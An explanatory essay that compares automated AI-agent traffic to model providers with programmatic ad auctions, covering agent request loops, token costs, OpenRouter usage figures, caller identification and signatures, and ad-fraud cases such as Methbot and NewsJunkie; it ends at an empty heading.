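# What Goes Wrong When Most AI Model Queries Come from Automated Agents

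## How agents use AI models, and how ad auctions work

A large language model, or AI model, is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run these models and sell access to them. For the first couple of years after ChatGPT came out, the input usually came from a person typing into a chat window. Increasingly, it comes from another program, which uses the reply to choose its next step. Estimates of how much traffic now comes from such programs vary a lot depending on who measures it and where.

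Companies that run, buy from or audit an AI service used to be able to rely on a person noticing a silly answer or a doubled bill. Without that person, some routine jobs become hard, such as identifying who is sending queries or confirming that the buyer got what it paid for. Online advertising faced these problems much earlier. As AdExchanger's *The Programmatic Auction Is Changing In Real Time* notes, the first real-time ad auction took place nearly twenty years ago, and software has been buying ad space from software ever since. That market's failures are a reasonable first guess at what can go wrong when agents buy from AI models, provided the two systems are alike in the relevant ways.

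### The basic terms

Models read and write text in tokens. A token is roughly a short word or part of one, and providers measure and bill usage by the token. Programs reach a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send data to another. Each call to a model is a request, or query, and the text sent in it is the prompt.

An agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over many steps, calling models and tools without a person approving each call. The tools are other programs, such as a web search, a calendar or a command line. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from chatbots, which interact only with their users, and from traditional software, which needs a fully specified task. An agent can work from a vague task and act on the outside world, for instance on a flight-booking site. The person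 or organisation it acts for is its principal. Chan and colleagues point out that an agent is not a legal entity. Someone else therefore has to answer for a wrong purchase, and identifying them requires a way to trace the agent's actions to a principal.

A router is a company or program that receives requests and passes them to one of several model providers. By late 2025, OpenRouter, a well-known router, offered more than 300 models from over 60 providers through a single connection, according to *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenRouter logs the time, model, provider and token counts of each request, along with details such as whether the sender cancelled. The study used only those logs, not the text of any prompt or reply.

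### One instruction, many requests

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a developer's request, such as fixing a bug. The agent builds a prompt from the request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it returns a tool call, the agent runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the extended prompt to the model. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call, and control returns to the developer. Anthropic and others use the term "harness" for the software around the model that supplies the tools and keeps the loop going.

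Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes how an agent handles the instruction "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The model responds to the first request with a command to run the tests, and three fail. It responds to the second with calls to read two files, and to the third with an edit and a command to rerun the tests, which now pass. Its fourth response is a sentence reporting the fix. One human instruction has therefore led to four requests, and the developer needs to read only the last response.

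Real bugs take longer to fix. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces how an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired a bug in Astropy, a Python library for astronomers. The repair took 31 requests. The agent wrote a plan in the first. By request 10 it was reading a test file and writing a script to reproduce the bug. It wrote its own test script at request 17, ran tests at requests 23 and 28, and wrote a summary in the last. Across all 500 bugs the team gave this model, about two thirds of the requests went to exploring and changing the code. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) reports that GPT-5 averaged about 31 tool calls on the same set of bugs, and two of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder models averaged about 50.

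"Dozens of requests" is therefore a fair description of an agent handling a bug from start to finish, but most instructions lead to far fewer. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) recorded the everyday work of 43 developers with Codex and with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An instruction led to 8.8 requests on average. Half of all instructions led to at most two, presumably because many are small corrections to work already under way. The top tenth led to 20 or more, and the top hundredth to 86 or more. A few long runs make up much of the traffic, so planning for the average would misjudge both short and long runs.

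The balance between people and machines is clearer per session. *CacheWise* (Tiwari, Peter and colleagues, 2026) found that, at the median, tool outputs triggered requests 20 times as often as people did. Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern, with one human-triggered request and 15 tool-triggered ones in the median session. This agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because both teams are based at the University of Washington and recorded nearby users, so neither sample represents all developers.

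Each message in a prompt carries a role, but people do not write all the messages labeled "user". *TraceDance* (2026) found that people wrote 74.8% of these messages in Claude Code sessions and 30.8% in sessions of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. OpenClaw's harness generated the rest, which were reminders, stored instructions and scheduled wake-up messages.

Settings determine what a person sees between giving an agent an instruction and receiving its closing message. A developer who builds an agent into a product can have the harness report every step or only the final result with its token count and cost. The developer also decides which tools run freely and which need approval. Anthropic's kit sets no limit on steps or spending unless the developer adds one. People used to look at an agent's work in progress mainly when it asked for approval, but these prompts are becoming rarer.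 According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on the company's Pro, Max and Team plans have sent each action to an automated check instead of to the user since August 2026. When Claude Code did ask, users approved 97% of the prompts, but they rejected 39% of plans.

The loop also explains why an agent's bill differs so much from a chat user's. Most of the agent's bill is for rereading old text. Every request carries the conversation so far, so the text grows at each step, by about 1,800 tokens in Zhu and colleagues' records. At that rate, excluding the opening prompt, the last of 31 requests carries 55,800 tokens, and all 31 together carry 1,800 × (1 + 2 + … + 31) = 892,800, of which only 55,800 are new. Providers reduce the cost by storing repeated input and billing these cached tokens at roughly a tenth of the normal input rate. Output costs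 the most per token. In the developers' records, 95.7% of input tokens came from the cache, and even at the discount they made up 59.5% of the estimated cost, against 11.2% for output.

### One ad impression

An impression is one showing of one ad. Real-time bidding is the automated auction of a single impression while the page or app is loading. Advertisers bid through a buying platform, known in the trade as a demand-side platform (DSP), and publishers offer their ad space through a selling platform, or supply-side platform (SSP). The steps below follow *Programmatic Auction Definitions*, a primer by IAB Tech Lab, the advertising industry's technical standards body. The final version came out only in June 2026, according to PPC Land's *IAB Tech Lab finally defines what a programmatic auction actually is* (2026).

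1. A reader opens a news page. The page contains a small piece of code for each ad space, an ad tag, and *Establishing Trust in Online Advertising with Signed Transactions* (2020) describes how the tag makes the reader's browser call the publisher's ad server. If the publisher has already sold the space directly to an advertiser, the server can fill it and no auction takes place.
2. Otherwise an ad request goes out to selling platforms, usually several at once. Each should check that the sender has the right to sell this space, and may add data about the reader.
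3. The selling platforms send bid requests to buying platforms. A bid request holds what *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law* (2025) calls "a broad array of data" about the person, the device and the site.
4. Each buying platform compares the request with its advertisers' campaigns and returns a price and an ad, or nothing. It has very little time: *Feedback Control of Real-Time Display Advertising* (2016) gives 100 milliseconds as a typical limit.
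5. The selling platform discards bids that are late, malformed or against the publisher's rules, ranks the others and passes on one or more winners. Price counts heavily in the ranking, but rarely alone.
6. A final auctioneer, often the publisher's ad server, makes the last choice. A bid can win at the selling platform and still lose here, for instance to an ad that the publisher sold directly.
7. The winner's ad appears, unless the reader has already left. Signals from the page notify the companies involved, and they record an impression. The ad has then appeared on the page, which is no guarantee that it came into view, let alone that anyone looked at it.
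8. Money moves down the chain afterwards. The advertiser pays the buying platform, often through an agency; the buying platform pays the selling platform; the selling platform pays the publisher. The companies on the way keep fees. Most of them compare their records monthly and sort out the differences.

Older accounts describe a separate ad exchange that runs the auction, but many selling platforms now run it themselves. Ad space can also pass from one selling platform to another before it reaches a buyer. IAB Tech Lab says more than two or three such hops are rare, while an executive at the selling platform OpenX told AdExchanger that up to 72 companies had been involved with one piece of ad space in some cases. Both can be true, since 72 is an extreme case and may include companies that handle data without reselling anything. OpenX also markets itself as offering shorter chains, so it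 has a reason to mention the longest ones.

The whole process, from the reader's click to the ad, typically takes under a tenth of a second, according to the *Digital Advertising Auction Transparency Standards* (2026) of the Media Rating Council, a US body that audits audience measurement. The council also reports that the vast majority of money in ad auctions now goes through closed platforms for search, social media and retail, where one company runs every step. Open real-time bidding, which has the long chain and the many outside observers, is the smaller part, so evidence from it describes only the portion of the market that outsiders could study.

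### What the two systems share, and where they differ

| | Real-time ad auction | Agent calling an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks | The publisher's page or app, when someone or something loads it | The agent, for its principal, mostly in response to a tool's output |
| Who pays | The advertiser, often through an agency | The principal, or the company whose product contains the agent |
| What the bill counts | Impressions, usually priced by the thousand | Tokens, with separate prices for fresh input, cached input and output |
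| Who stands between | Buying and selling platforms, exchanges, resellers, data and verification firms | Possibly the agent's maker, a cloud company and a router; sometimes nobody |
| Who can check the result | The advertiser, later and indirectly | The principal, where it can test or read the output |

The first two rows differ in whether the side that sends a request also pays for it. In advertising, the seller's side sends the request and the buyer's side pays, so a dishonest seller earns more by inventing requests. A request to an AI model normally comes from the side that pays for it, so anyone who sends worthless ones needs either a motive other than revenue from the requests or someone else's account to charge.

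AI buyers are better off in the last row. An advertiser rarely learns whether a particular impression worked. Most people who see an ad do nothing traceable, and when someone does buy, the evidence appears later in separate systems that have to guess which ad led to the sale. Code is easier to check. *FlowPlan* (2026) names several benchmarks that grade coding agents by testing their final patches, and a company can test changes to its own software in the same way before accepting them. It can then calculate its cost per accepted result by dividing total spending by the number of results that passed its check. Instructions in Zhu and colleagues' records averaged about $1.01 each at list prices. If a buyer accepted the results of 60 out of 100 such instructions, each accepted result would cost $1.68. That figure is more useful than a price per token because, as Bai and colleagues note, users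 also pay for failed tasks.

This advantage has limits. Some work, such as a summary of a contract, has no test suite. In the Astropy repair, the agent wrote some of its own tests, and a buyer who relies on those has verified little. Passing a test also doesn't show which model did the work or how many tokens it actually used.

AI model requests also differ from ad auctions in how they are priced. Most requests have a list price per million tokens, and nobody bids. Findings about auctions apply to agents only where agents compete for something, whether ad space, scarce goods, or computing capacity if a provider chooses to auction it. Spending can still get out of control at a list price, because the price doesn't limit the number of requests, but the mechanism differs from that of an auction and requires a different safeguard.

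The ad trade and AI providers treat machine traffic differently. Advertisers pay for human attention, so the ad trade classes any view or click that does not come from a person with real interest as "invalid traffic", whether the cause is fraud or a harmless bot. For an AI provider, a machine caller is a normal customer, and quite possibly its best one. Two decades of work on telling bots from people therefore carries over less well than one would hope. Proof that a caller is software is of almost no use to an AI provider, which needs to know whether a principal is behind the call and wants the work done.

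With those reservations, four failures known from advertising are worth looking for in AI services. The first is fake demand, activity that looks like interest but isn't. The second is opaque intermediaries, companies in the chain that the buyer cannot see or whose role it cannot establish. The third is escalating bids, a risk wherever advertisers use autobidders, which are programs that set an advertiser's bids to meet a goal such as a budget or a minimum return. Bids can escalate because each program reacts to prices that the others helped to set. The fourth is weak audit trails. To reconstruct a purchase, an auditor needs log-level data, which records each transaction rather than totals, and the records of different companies must fit together. The match rate measures how well they fit, as the share of transactions whose records can be joined across every company in the chain.

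Output that no person reads is a bigger problem with AI models than in advertising, where it is mild. An advertiser can look at a finished ad before it runs, but a model writes each reply afresh, and most replies inside an agent's loop go straight into the next prompt. In the Astropy repair, a developer could have read the summary without seeing the other 30 replies, including any in which the work first went wrong.

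## Measuring automated traffic and identifying the callers

Most public figures on how far agents have replaced people as users of AI models come from OpenRouter, because it handles traffic to many providers and publishes totals. OpenRouter's *Cache is Crucial* (2026) reports that agents on its network used more tokens than people for the first time on 6 February 2026. By August they used about five times as many, and by the last week of September about seven times. EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026) reports that API keys that OpenRouter labels agentic accounted for 76% of the 790 trillion tokens it handled in October, up from 8% a year earlier.

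Agents account for a clear majority of tokens on OpenRouter. Their share of requests and spending looks much closer to half, and their share of tasks is probably even smaller.

### How OpenRouter sorts its traffic

An API key is a secret string that a program sends with each request so that the provider knows which account to bill. OpenRouter labels every key agentic, human or mixed once a month, using signals such as how often its requests involve tool calls, how many turns its conversations have and how quickly its requests follow one another. A commentary, *Agent Token Usage Surpasses Humans, OpenAI Releases In-House Chip Benchmarks* (2026), counts seven such signals and notes that OpenRouter has not published their weights. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the classification or find out how many keys would change label if the weights changed slightly.

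Some misclassifications are predictable. A shop's chatbot may send questions from thousands of customers through one API key. The requests arrive seconds apart and call a tool to check the stock, so the key looks agentic even though people typed the questions. An agent that runs once an hour to summarise an inbox could be mistaken for a person.

If September's sevenfold ratio still held in October, human keys produced about 11% of the tokens and mixed keys about 13%. Even if people produced every token from the mixed keys, agents would still account for 76% of the total. Only large errors in the agentic label could overturn that majority.

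It is harder to tell whether OpenRouter's traffic is typical of all model use. Its chief operating officer, Chris Clark, put its traffic at roughly 1% of the total, according to SaaStr, a media company for software businesses. In late 2025, OpenRouter handled a little over a trillion tokens a day, while OpenAI's API alone handled about 8.6 trillion, according to Andreessen Horowitz's *The State of AI*. OpenRouter's figures could overstate or understate the agents' share. Its customers are mostly developers, who use agents more than most people do, and it misses ChatGPT's users, which would make the figures too high. But it also misses the many developers who connect Codex and Claude Code directly to the companies that make them, which would make the figures too low.

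### Correcting the reports

OpenRouter's figures spread in August 2026 through its head of data, Peter Walker, and an a16z newsletter, and several retellings misstated them. Renascence's *AI is becoming AI's biggest customer* (2026) dates the crossover to February 2025, which can't be right because agentic keys produced only 8% of tokens in October 2025. OpenRouter was also far too small in February. The August figures imply that agents alone were using half a trillion tokens a day at the crossover, whereas OpenRouter's volume grew from about 300 billion tokens a week to just under 6 trillion in the year to November 2025, according to a16z's *Jevons or Bust*.

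That last figure also depends on a second correction, from weekly totals to daily ones. Walker's chart showed agents at 7.3 trillion tokens and people at 1.4 trillion on 10 August, as a seven-day moving average. *Agent Token Usage Surpasses Humans* calls these weekly totals, but they only make sense as daily ones. A combined 8.7 trillion a day is about 270 trillion a month, close to the "300T+" a month that OpenRouter displayed on its home page in early September, whereas 8.7 trillion a week is only about 38 trillion a month. DeepSeek's models alone handled 3 trillion tokens a day on the network, according to Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026).

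The growth rates provide another check. Agents' use had grown 14-fold since the crossover and people's 2.8-fold. Dividing the August figures by those rates gives 0.52 trillion a day for agents and 0.50 trillion for people in early February. These are nearly equal, as they should be on the day agents overtook people. They add up to about a trillion a day, and OpenRouter's total for January, a twenty-fifth of October's, also works out to about a trillion a day.

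The mistake may have affected another number. The same commentary puts one program, Hermes Agent, at roughly 20% of all agent traffic, based on 1.5 trillion tokens in one week. That percentage comes from dividing 1.5 trillion by 7.3 trillion. If the 7.3 trillion is a daily figure and the 1.5 trillion is weekly, the share is only about 3%.

Reports also disagree on the share of agents' tokens that come from the cache. Some put it at nearly 70%, while the a16z newsletter, as PPC Land (2026) reports it, puts it at more than 85%. OpenRouter's later figures support the higher number for the summer, since the cached share rose from about 60% in January to just under 90% in September. The lower number may be an average over the months in between, though this is a guess.

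### Requests, spending and tasks

Token counts weight all tokens equally, regardless of price. According to its *Data API* documentation, OpenRouter's public rankings add prompt and output tokens together, but an output token can cost fifty times as much as a cached one. The table shows how a fivefold lead in tokens changes when measured by cost. It uses OpenRouter's list prices for Claude Sonnet 5 and its September breakdown of agents' tokens: 87% cached input, 12% fresh input and 1% output. For people, OpenRouter reports about 12% output and says only that fresh input makes up the majority, so the example assumes 60% fresh input and 28% cached.

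| | Price per million tokens | Agents, 5 million tokens | People, 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | $0.20 | 4.35 million: $0.87 | 0.28 million: $0.06 |
| Fresh input | $2.00 | 0.60 million: $1.20 | 0.60 million: $1.20 |
| Output | $10.00 | 0.05 million: $0.50 | 0.12 million: $1.20 |
| Total | | $2.57 | $2.46 |

Agents use five times as many tokens as people, but their bill is almost the same. It would stay between 0.9 and 1.1 times the people's bill if people's assumed share of fresh input were anywhere from 51% to 88%. At September's sevenfold token ratio, it would be about one and a half times. *Agent Token Usage Surpasses Humans* estimates a factor of two for August but seems to leave out output, which makes up a much larger part of what people buy than of what agents buy.

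The example assumes that agents and people use the same model, and it ignores the extra fee that some providers charge for storing input the first time. Agents' share of spending is lower if their owners choose cheaper models for routine steps, and higher if they choose the strongest models for long coding jobs. OpenRouter's total revenue is consistent with the example. Between the weeks of 5 January and 16 November 2026, its paid tokens grew 44-fold but spending grew only 7.6-fold, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026), so a budget forecast from token growth alone would have been far too high.

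Requests are the most literal reading of "queries", but there is less evidence about them. Clark gave figures for one leading model family. About 55% of requests offered the model tools, and the model used them 83% of the time, so 46% of its replies ended in a tool call. Since a tool call normally leads to another request, machines triggered a little under half of the requests on that family. SaaStr's *The Real Data on AI Agents* reports that the share on Anthropic's models had risen from under 5% to over 25% in twelve months. Tool calls are a rough measure of automated traffic, because they include a chatbot looking up the weather for someone and miss a script that sends a thousand prompts without tools.

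Counting tasks shrinks the agents' share further. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) published the usage from a project on which Codex worked for 52 minutes: 32.5 million cached tokens, 700,700 of other input and 148,000 of output. At API prices it would have cost $23.28. If a question to a chatbot takes 3,000 tokens, this one project used as many tokens as about 11,000 questions. Nobody seems to have published a count of tasks for a whole provider, and a task would be hard to define, since an agent can split one job into hundreds of smaller ones.

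The right unit for measuring traffic depends on the purpose. A provider planning computing capacity needs token counts, split by type, while a finance department needs spending figures. For supervision, the number of requests matters most, because each request produces a reply that someone might have to check.

### Anthropic's and Cloudflare's figures

Two other numbers often appear beside OpenRouter's, but both measure something else. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that 77% of business use of its API was automated. Its classifier looks at how the user and the model shared the work, not at what sent the request. A conversation counts as automation if the user hands over the whole task, and as augmentation if the two work it out together. A script that translates 10,000 product descriptions, one request each, therefore counts as automated even though it involves no agent. About half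 of the conversations in Anthropic's own chat app also counted as automated, although people do the typing there. The automated share of API use fell in early 2026, as agents were overtaking people on OpenRouter. The two trends need not conflict, because an agent that goes back and forth with a developer can count as augmentation and still use a huge number of tokens.

Cloudflare, which delivers and protects a large share of the world's websites, reported that automated requests made up 57.5% of its web-page requests by June 2026, the first time on record that they outnumbered human ones. PPC Land took the figure from guidance by IAB Australia, an advertising trade body.

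A web-page request goes to a website, while a model query goes to an AI provider, and either can happen without the other. Search engines' crawlers, price scrapers and programs that check whether a site is still up all fetch pages, and many of them use no AI model. A coding agent can send dozens of model queries while editing files on a developer's laptop, without opening a web page. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026) summarises an analysis by Human Security, a company that detects bots, of more than a quadrillion online interactions in 2025. AI-driven traffic nearly tripled that year. Traffic from agents and agentic browsers grew fastest, but it was still a tiny percentage of the total. We can therefore learn very little about agents from Cloudflare's majority, and nothing about how many queries the AI providers receive.

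### Identifying a single caller

Traffic totals are still useful when some keys are mislabeled, but a company can't rely on them to decide whether to serve, bill or block a particular caller. It has to be clear about what it needs to know about that caller. A website that sells concert tickets may care whether the caller is a machine, while an AI provider mainly needs to know whose machine it is and what its principal has authorised it to do.

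The easiest method is to let callers identify themselves. On the web, each request carries a "user agent" header, a line of text that names the program making it. *Usage charts for my LLM tool against OpenRouter* (Willison, 2025) describes a similar arrangement at OpenRouter, where tools can add optional headers that credit them with the tokens they use. These labels are not proof of identity, since any program can copy another's name or claim to be Chrome. *Agentic Traffic Jumped 6900% Year-Over-Year* (TinyFish, 2026) reports that 5.7% of the labels that claim to belong to AI crawlers are fake. TinyFish is a vendor, and its figure can include only the fakes that someone caught.

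A site can check a label if the operator also publishes the IP addresses that its agents use. A request labeled as OpenAI's that arrives from an unlisted address is suspect. The check fails for agents that run on the user's own computer, because their requests come from an ordinary home connection. It also needs the operators' cooperation, which few have offered. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 prominent agents by academic researchers, found only seven that published both a stable name and their address ranges. Several others presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser.

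Self-declaration reduces privacy only a little, because the label identifies a program and not its user. Willison noticed that "someone" had been sending a lot of traffic to one of Alibaba's Qwen models through his plug-in, but he couldn't tell who from the headers. That protects the user's privacy, though it also limits what an investigator can learn.

Behavioural classification, the method behind OpenRouter's labels, needs no cooperation from the caller. It estimates the probability that software is driving the requests but can't identify the software's owner. An agent can evade it by waiting between requests or spreading its work over several keys. Advertising bot filters also have to deal with software that imitates people. Flat-rate subscriptions give users of AI services another reason to disguise their agents. Willison paid a monthly fee, so his $23.28 session cost him nothing extra.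 A provider that sells a cheap plan meant for human chat will lose money on every agent that passes for a person.

A provider can measure how often its classifier is wrong by running it on keys whose use it already knows, such as those used by its own test agents and its employees' chat accounts. It can also check its ordinary logs for possible errors, such as a key labeled "human" that sends requests around the clock, or one whose label changes every month although the customer's product hasn't changed.

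How much a classifier intrudes on privacy depends on the data it uses. Request times and tool counts show when someone works, but not what they are working on. Websites often also record mouse movements and technical details of a visitor's browser. Those browser details can be distinctive enough to recognise the same person on other sites, so using them to detect automated visitors involves tracking human visitors too.

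### Signed requests

A cryptographic signature is much harder to fake than a name. Web Bot Auth, a draft standard that Cloudflare engineers proposed in 2025, applies signatures to agents that visit websites. It works as follows:

1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed address on its own web domain.
2. For each request, the agent uses the private key to sign the name of the site it is visiting, the time and an expiry time. It attaches the signature and a pointer to the operator's domain.
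3. The site, or a company such as Cloudflare acting for it, fetches the public key and checks that the signature fits and has not expired.
4. The site then applies whatever rule it has for that operator. It might let the agent in, limit its speed or turn it away.

A valid signature proves that someone holding the operator's private key signed a request to the receiving site within the last few minutes. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests this way, so a site can tell it from an imitator without keeping a list of IP addresses.

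In its basic form, the signature covers the name of the site but not the page requested or the data the agent submits. Someone who intercepts a signed request could therefore reuse the signature for a different page on the same site until it expires, unless the site accepts each signature only once. Anyone who steals the private key can sign any request. If the signature comes from a newly registered domain, it shows that the same caller has returned but not who that caller is.

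The easiest way for an agent to evade the system is not to sign its requests. If it also imitates Chrome, a site can't use the missing signature to tell it from a human visitor, since neither signs. Signatures let honest operators prove who they are, which helps a site that wants to admit some agents and block everything else that looks automated. To find agents disguised as human visitors, the site has to rely on their behaviour.

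How much signatures reduce privacy depends on who holds the keys. If all of an operator's customers share one key, a site learns which company's agent is visiting but not for whom. If each customer has a separate key, any two sites could compare records and link a customer's visits. Anonymous credentials, a newer kind of cryptography, could let an agent prove that it belongs to a paying customer in good standing without revealing which one. If sites start to treat every unsigned visitor as a suspect, people who use no agent but have an unusual browser will face more checks.

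### Whose machine, and with what authority

Suppose a travel company offers an agent that runs on Anthropic's model, and a customer asks it to book a flight for less than $400. Anthropic receives requests with the travel company's API key. The airline receives page requests, perhaps signed by the travel company. Both know which company is calling, but neither knows who the customer is or about the $400 limit. The keys and signatures would still be valid if the agent booked a $900 seat.

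Chan and colleagues call the missing link identity binding, which means tying an agent or its actions to a person or company that can answer for them. An API key partly does this by identifying an account with a payment method. But a stolen key identifies the victim's account, and a key shared by thousands of the travel company's customers identifies only the company. OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs therefore let a business attach an opaque code for the end user to each request. The provider can then act against one abusive customer without cutting off the rest or learning the customer's name, because only the travel company can match the code to a person.

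That code is also self-declared, in this case by the business. A careless business might send the same code for everybody, and a dishonest one could invent a new code for each request, but both leave traces in the provider's logs. If a product has 50,000 customers and sends only one code, it is configured incorrectly. If no code ever appears twice, the business is probably hiding something, since real customers return.

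An agent's authority has to be proved separately, usually with a delegated access token (unrelated to the text tokens on the bill). The customer logs in to a service, such as a calendar, and approves a list of permissions. The service then issues the agent a credential that covers only those permissions and that the customer can revoke. An agent with permission only to read the calendar can't delete an appointment, whatever its model outputs. For purchases, Google's Agent Payments Protocol extends the idea with a signed statement of what the customer wants to buy and under which conditions. A seller can check the $400 limit against this statement before accepting the order.

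These credentials work only where the receiving service checks them. They limit what an agent can do but don't show whether a particular action was sensible. For example, an agent with valid permission to read a calendar can read it 10,000 times in an hour, and its principal may well have authorised every call without having a use for any of them.

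## Detecting fake and worthless requests

Some worthless requests are accidental, as when an agent reads a calendar 10,000 times in an hour and wastes its principal's money. Others are made because someone earns money from each one. The advertising industry has been trying to detect this second kind for years, and people in it still disagree about how bad the problem is.

### Who earns from a fake ad view

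Website owners who earn money for each click on their ads can commit click fraud by clicking on the ads themselves to raise their income. In practice a program does the clicking, and the same method works for views, app installs or anything else that triggers a payment.

Other companies in the chain can also earn money from the fraud without joining it or even knowing about it. Buying and selling platforms usually take a percentage of each view's price, and an agency's fee often grows with its client's spending. Even the firms that advertisers hire to keep bots away charge per thousand views, and three buyers interviewed for AdExchanger's *Adalytics* pointed out that they owe this fee whether or not the filter works.

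Refunds weaken a platform's incentive to overlook fake views, but AdExchanger's *Verification Providers Missed Easy-To-Spot Bots, Says Adalytics. What Went Wrong?* notes that publishers end up paying for the refunds. A platform keeps its fee on a fake view it doesn't notice, and returning the fee leaves it no better off than if the view had never happened.

### From Methbot to NewsJunkie

Methbot, which ran from 2014 to 2016, is the classic case of fake requests. *Russian Cybercriminal Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, describes the scheme. Aleksandr Zhukov ran a company that took payment for placing video ads on websites. Instead of placing them, he rented more than 2,000 data center servers and programmed them to load the ads on blank pages, which they falsely identified as pages of more than 6,000 real publishers, including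 The New York Times. The servers also imitated viewers by moving a mouse pointer, stopping videos midway and appearing logged in to Facebook. Zhukov leased over 765,000 IP addresses and registered them under the names of American internet providers, so that the servers looked like computers in homes and offices.

Estimates of what he earned differ widely. White Ops, the detection firm that exposed Methbot, told Fortune in December 2016 that the scheme produced 200 to 300 million fake views and $3 to $5 million a day. Prosecutors put the victims' total payments at just over $7 million, less than three days' income at White Ops' rate. White Ops' figures imply about $15 per thousand views, so the firm may have assumed that every fake view sold at the going rate for premium video. Prosecutors may have counted only the payments they could prove. The true figure could lie anywhere in between, and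 ad fraud estimates from companies that sell protection against it deserve some suspicion.

In July 2026, HUMAN Security (2026), formerly White Ops, announced that it had disrupted NewsJunkie, a scheme that faked viewers of streaming television. TV ads sell for more than web ads. Bots are also harder to spot on streaming TV because a server often inserts the ads into the video before it reaches the TV. No ad code then runs on the TV itself, so a detector has little to examine.

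Herbig, Joye and colleagues explain in *Satori Threat Intelligence Alert* that NewsJunkie's operators didn't use a TV at all. Their servers made up ad requests, each with a false device, app and IP address, and sent them to selling platforms. A second version routed automated traffic through home internet connections. At the peak, each seller in the scheme sent between hundreds of millions and nearly two billion fake bid requests a day.

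One app, which presented itself as a local news channel for Jacksonville, Florida, produced 42.2 billion bid requests in two months. That is about 8,000 a second, or roughly 700 a day for every resident of the city. Several things gave it away:

- The app had only 185 reviews. A Kansas City news app had twice as many reviews and about 1/360 of the bid requests.
- Jacksonville came 21st among the cities that the requests claimed to come from. Houston, Phoenix and Chicago led the list.
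- The IP address in a bid request often differed from the one that later appeared when the ad ran. On NewsJunkie's routes, unverified addresses were over 100 times as concentrated as at the median seller.
- Many of the sellers had been trading for less than six months, and most lacked the app owner's authorisation.

Each of these signs could have an innocent explanation. Former residents watch their old local news, and a badly configured server can report the wrong address. A more careful operator would have bought some reviews and spread the traffic over fifty apps. The case is convincing because all the signs point to fake traffic. Herbig and colleagues give no figure for the money lost, and the number of bid requests is a poor guide to the loss, since each request only offers ad space and many offers find no buyer.

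AI providers can adapt the comparison with reviews. An app's token count is more informative when compared with a number that its developer can't easily inflate, such as the number of paying customers.

Checks on IP addresses are becoming less useful. Krebs on Security (2026) reports on cheap TV boxes that the security firm Bitsight examined. Each box relays strangers' internet traffic through its owner's home connection while the television is on, and waits for ad-fraud jobs when the television is off. Because the traffic comes from a home, a filter that looks for data centers will let it through. Imitating a TV is also cheap. According to AdExchanger's *CleanTap Says It Easily Fooled Programmatic Tech With Spoofed CTV Devices*, a company called CleanTap attracted ad bids with a fake device built from less than $100 of hardware and some free code.

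### Testing the detectors on known bots

Bot detectors used in advertising can also be tested on known traffic. In March 2025 the analytics company Adalytics published *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration*, a study of three bots that visit websites for harmless reasons and record everything that loads, including ads. Every ad in these records was therefore shown to a bot. The study used more than a petabyte of the records, covering over two million websites and more than seven years.

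The records also included some of the detectors' classifications of the bots. Integral Ad Science (IAS), one of the two main verification firms for advertisers, sells publishers a tool that labels each visitor as valid or invalid. The label passes through the visitor's browser, so the bots saved it along with the rest of the page.

| Bot | Purpose | Does it declare itself? | IAS labeled it human |
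|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP Archive | Records how web pages are built | Yes, with a name on the ad trade's bot list since 2013 | 16% of the time |
| URLScan.io | Scans suspicious pages for security researchers | No, it looks like Chrome by default | 77% of the time |
| An unnamed company's crawler | Visits about seven million sites a month | No | Not measured |

The study's summary gives 17% for HTTP Archive instead of 16%. The URLScan figure comes from visits to over 1,200 sites between 2019 and 2024, and the HTTP Archive figure from visits between 2022 and 2024.

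IAS's failure to detect URLScan is understandable, because URLScan imitates a human visitor. HTTP Archive's crawler identifies itself and runs from Google's data centers, so anyone with the list can recognise it. It visited The Washington Post's site in each of 32 months, yet IAS labeled it human in 22 of them. IAS's tool also gave inconsistent results within a single URLScan visit to a Swiss news site, returning 40 "bot" verdicts and 17 "human" ones.

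Sometimes ads ran even though the detector had correctly identified a bot. In April 2023, IAS identified URLScan as a bot on Tripadvisor's Singapore site, but an Air New Zealand ad still ran. The ad's code mentioned a charge for IAS's bot-avoidance service. The buying and selling platforms decide whether to show a bot an ad, not the firm that identifies it. AI companies can similarly serve requests they have already flagged as bots if one team runs the classifier and another team's software decides which requests to serve.

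Industry sources gave AdExchanger several explanations for the missed bots. The bid request doesn't have to include the visitor's user agent, so a platform may never have passed it on. A former IAS employee said the company ran its detection code on only half of the traffic. Some platforms may also use outdated tables of IP addresses. One Hershey's ad meant for Wilmington, Delaware, went to a bot in Australia.

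The study gives no miss rate for DoubleVerify, IAS's main rival, or for HUMAN Security. One anonymous publisher told AdExchanger that DoubleVerify's tool for publishers had labeled URLScan human 21% of the time on the publisher's sites. The IAS figures apply only to its publisher tool, and advertisers buy a different product. The Media Rating Council had never audited the IAS publisher tool, according to its *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025). Adalytics itself warned readers against drawing conclusions about the size of the problem.

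### DoubleVerify's reply

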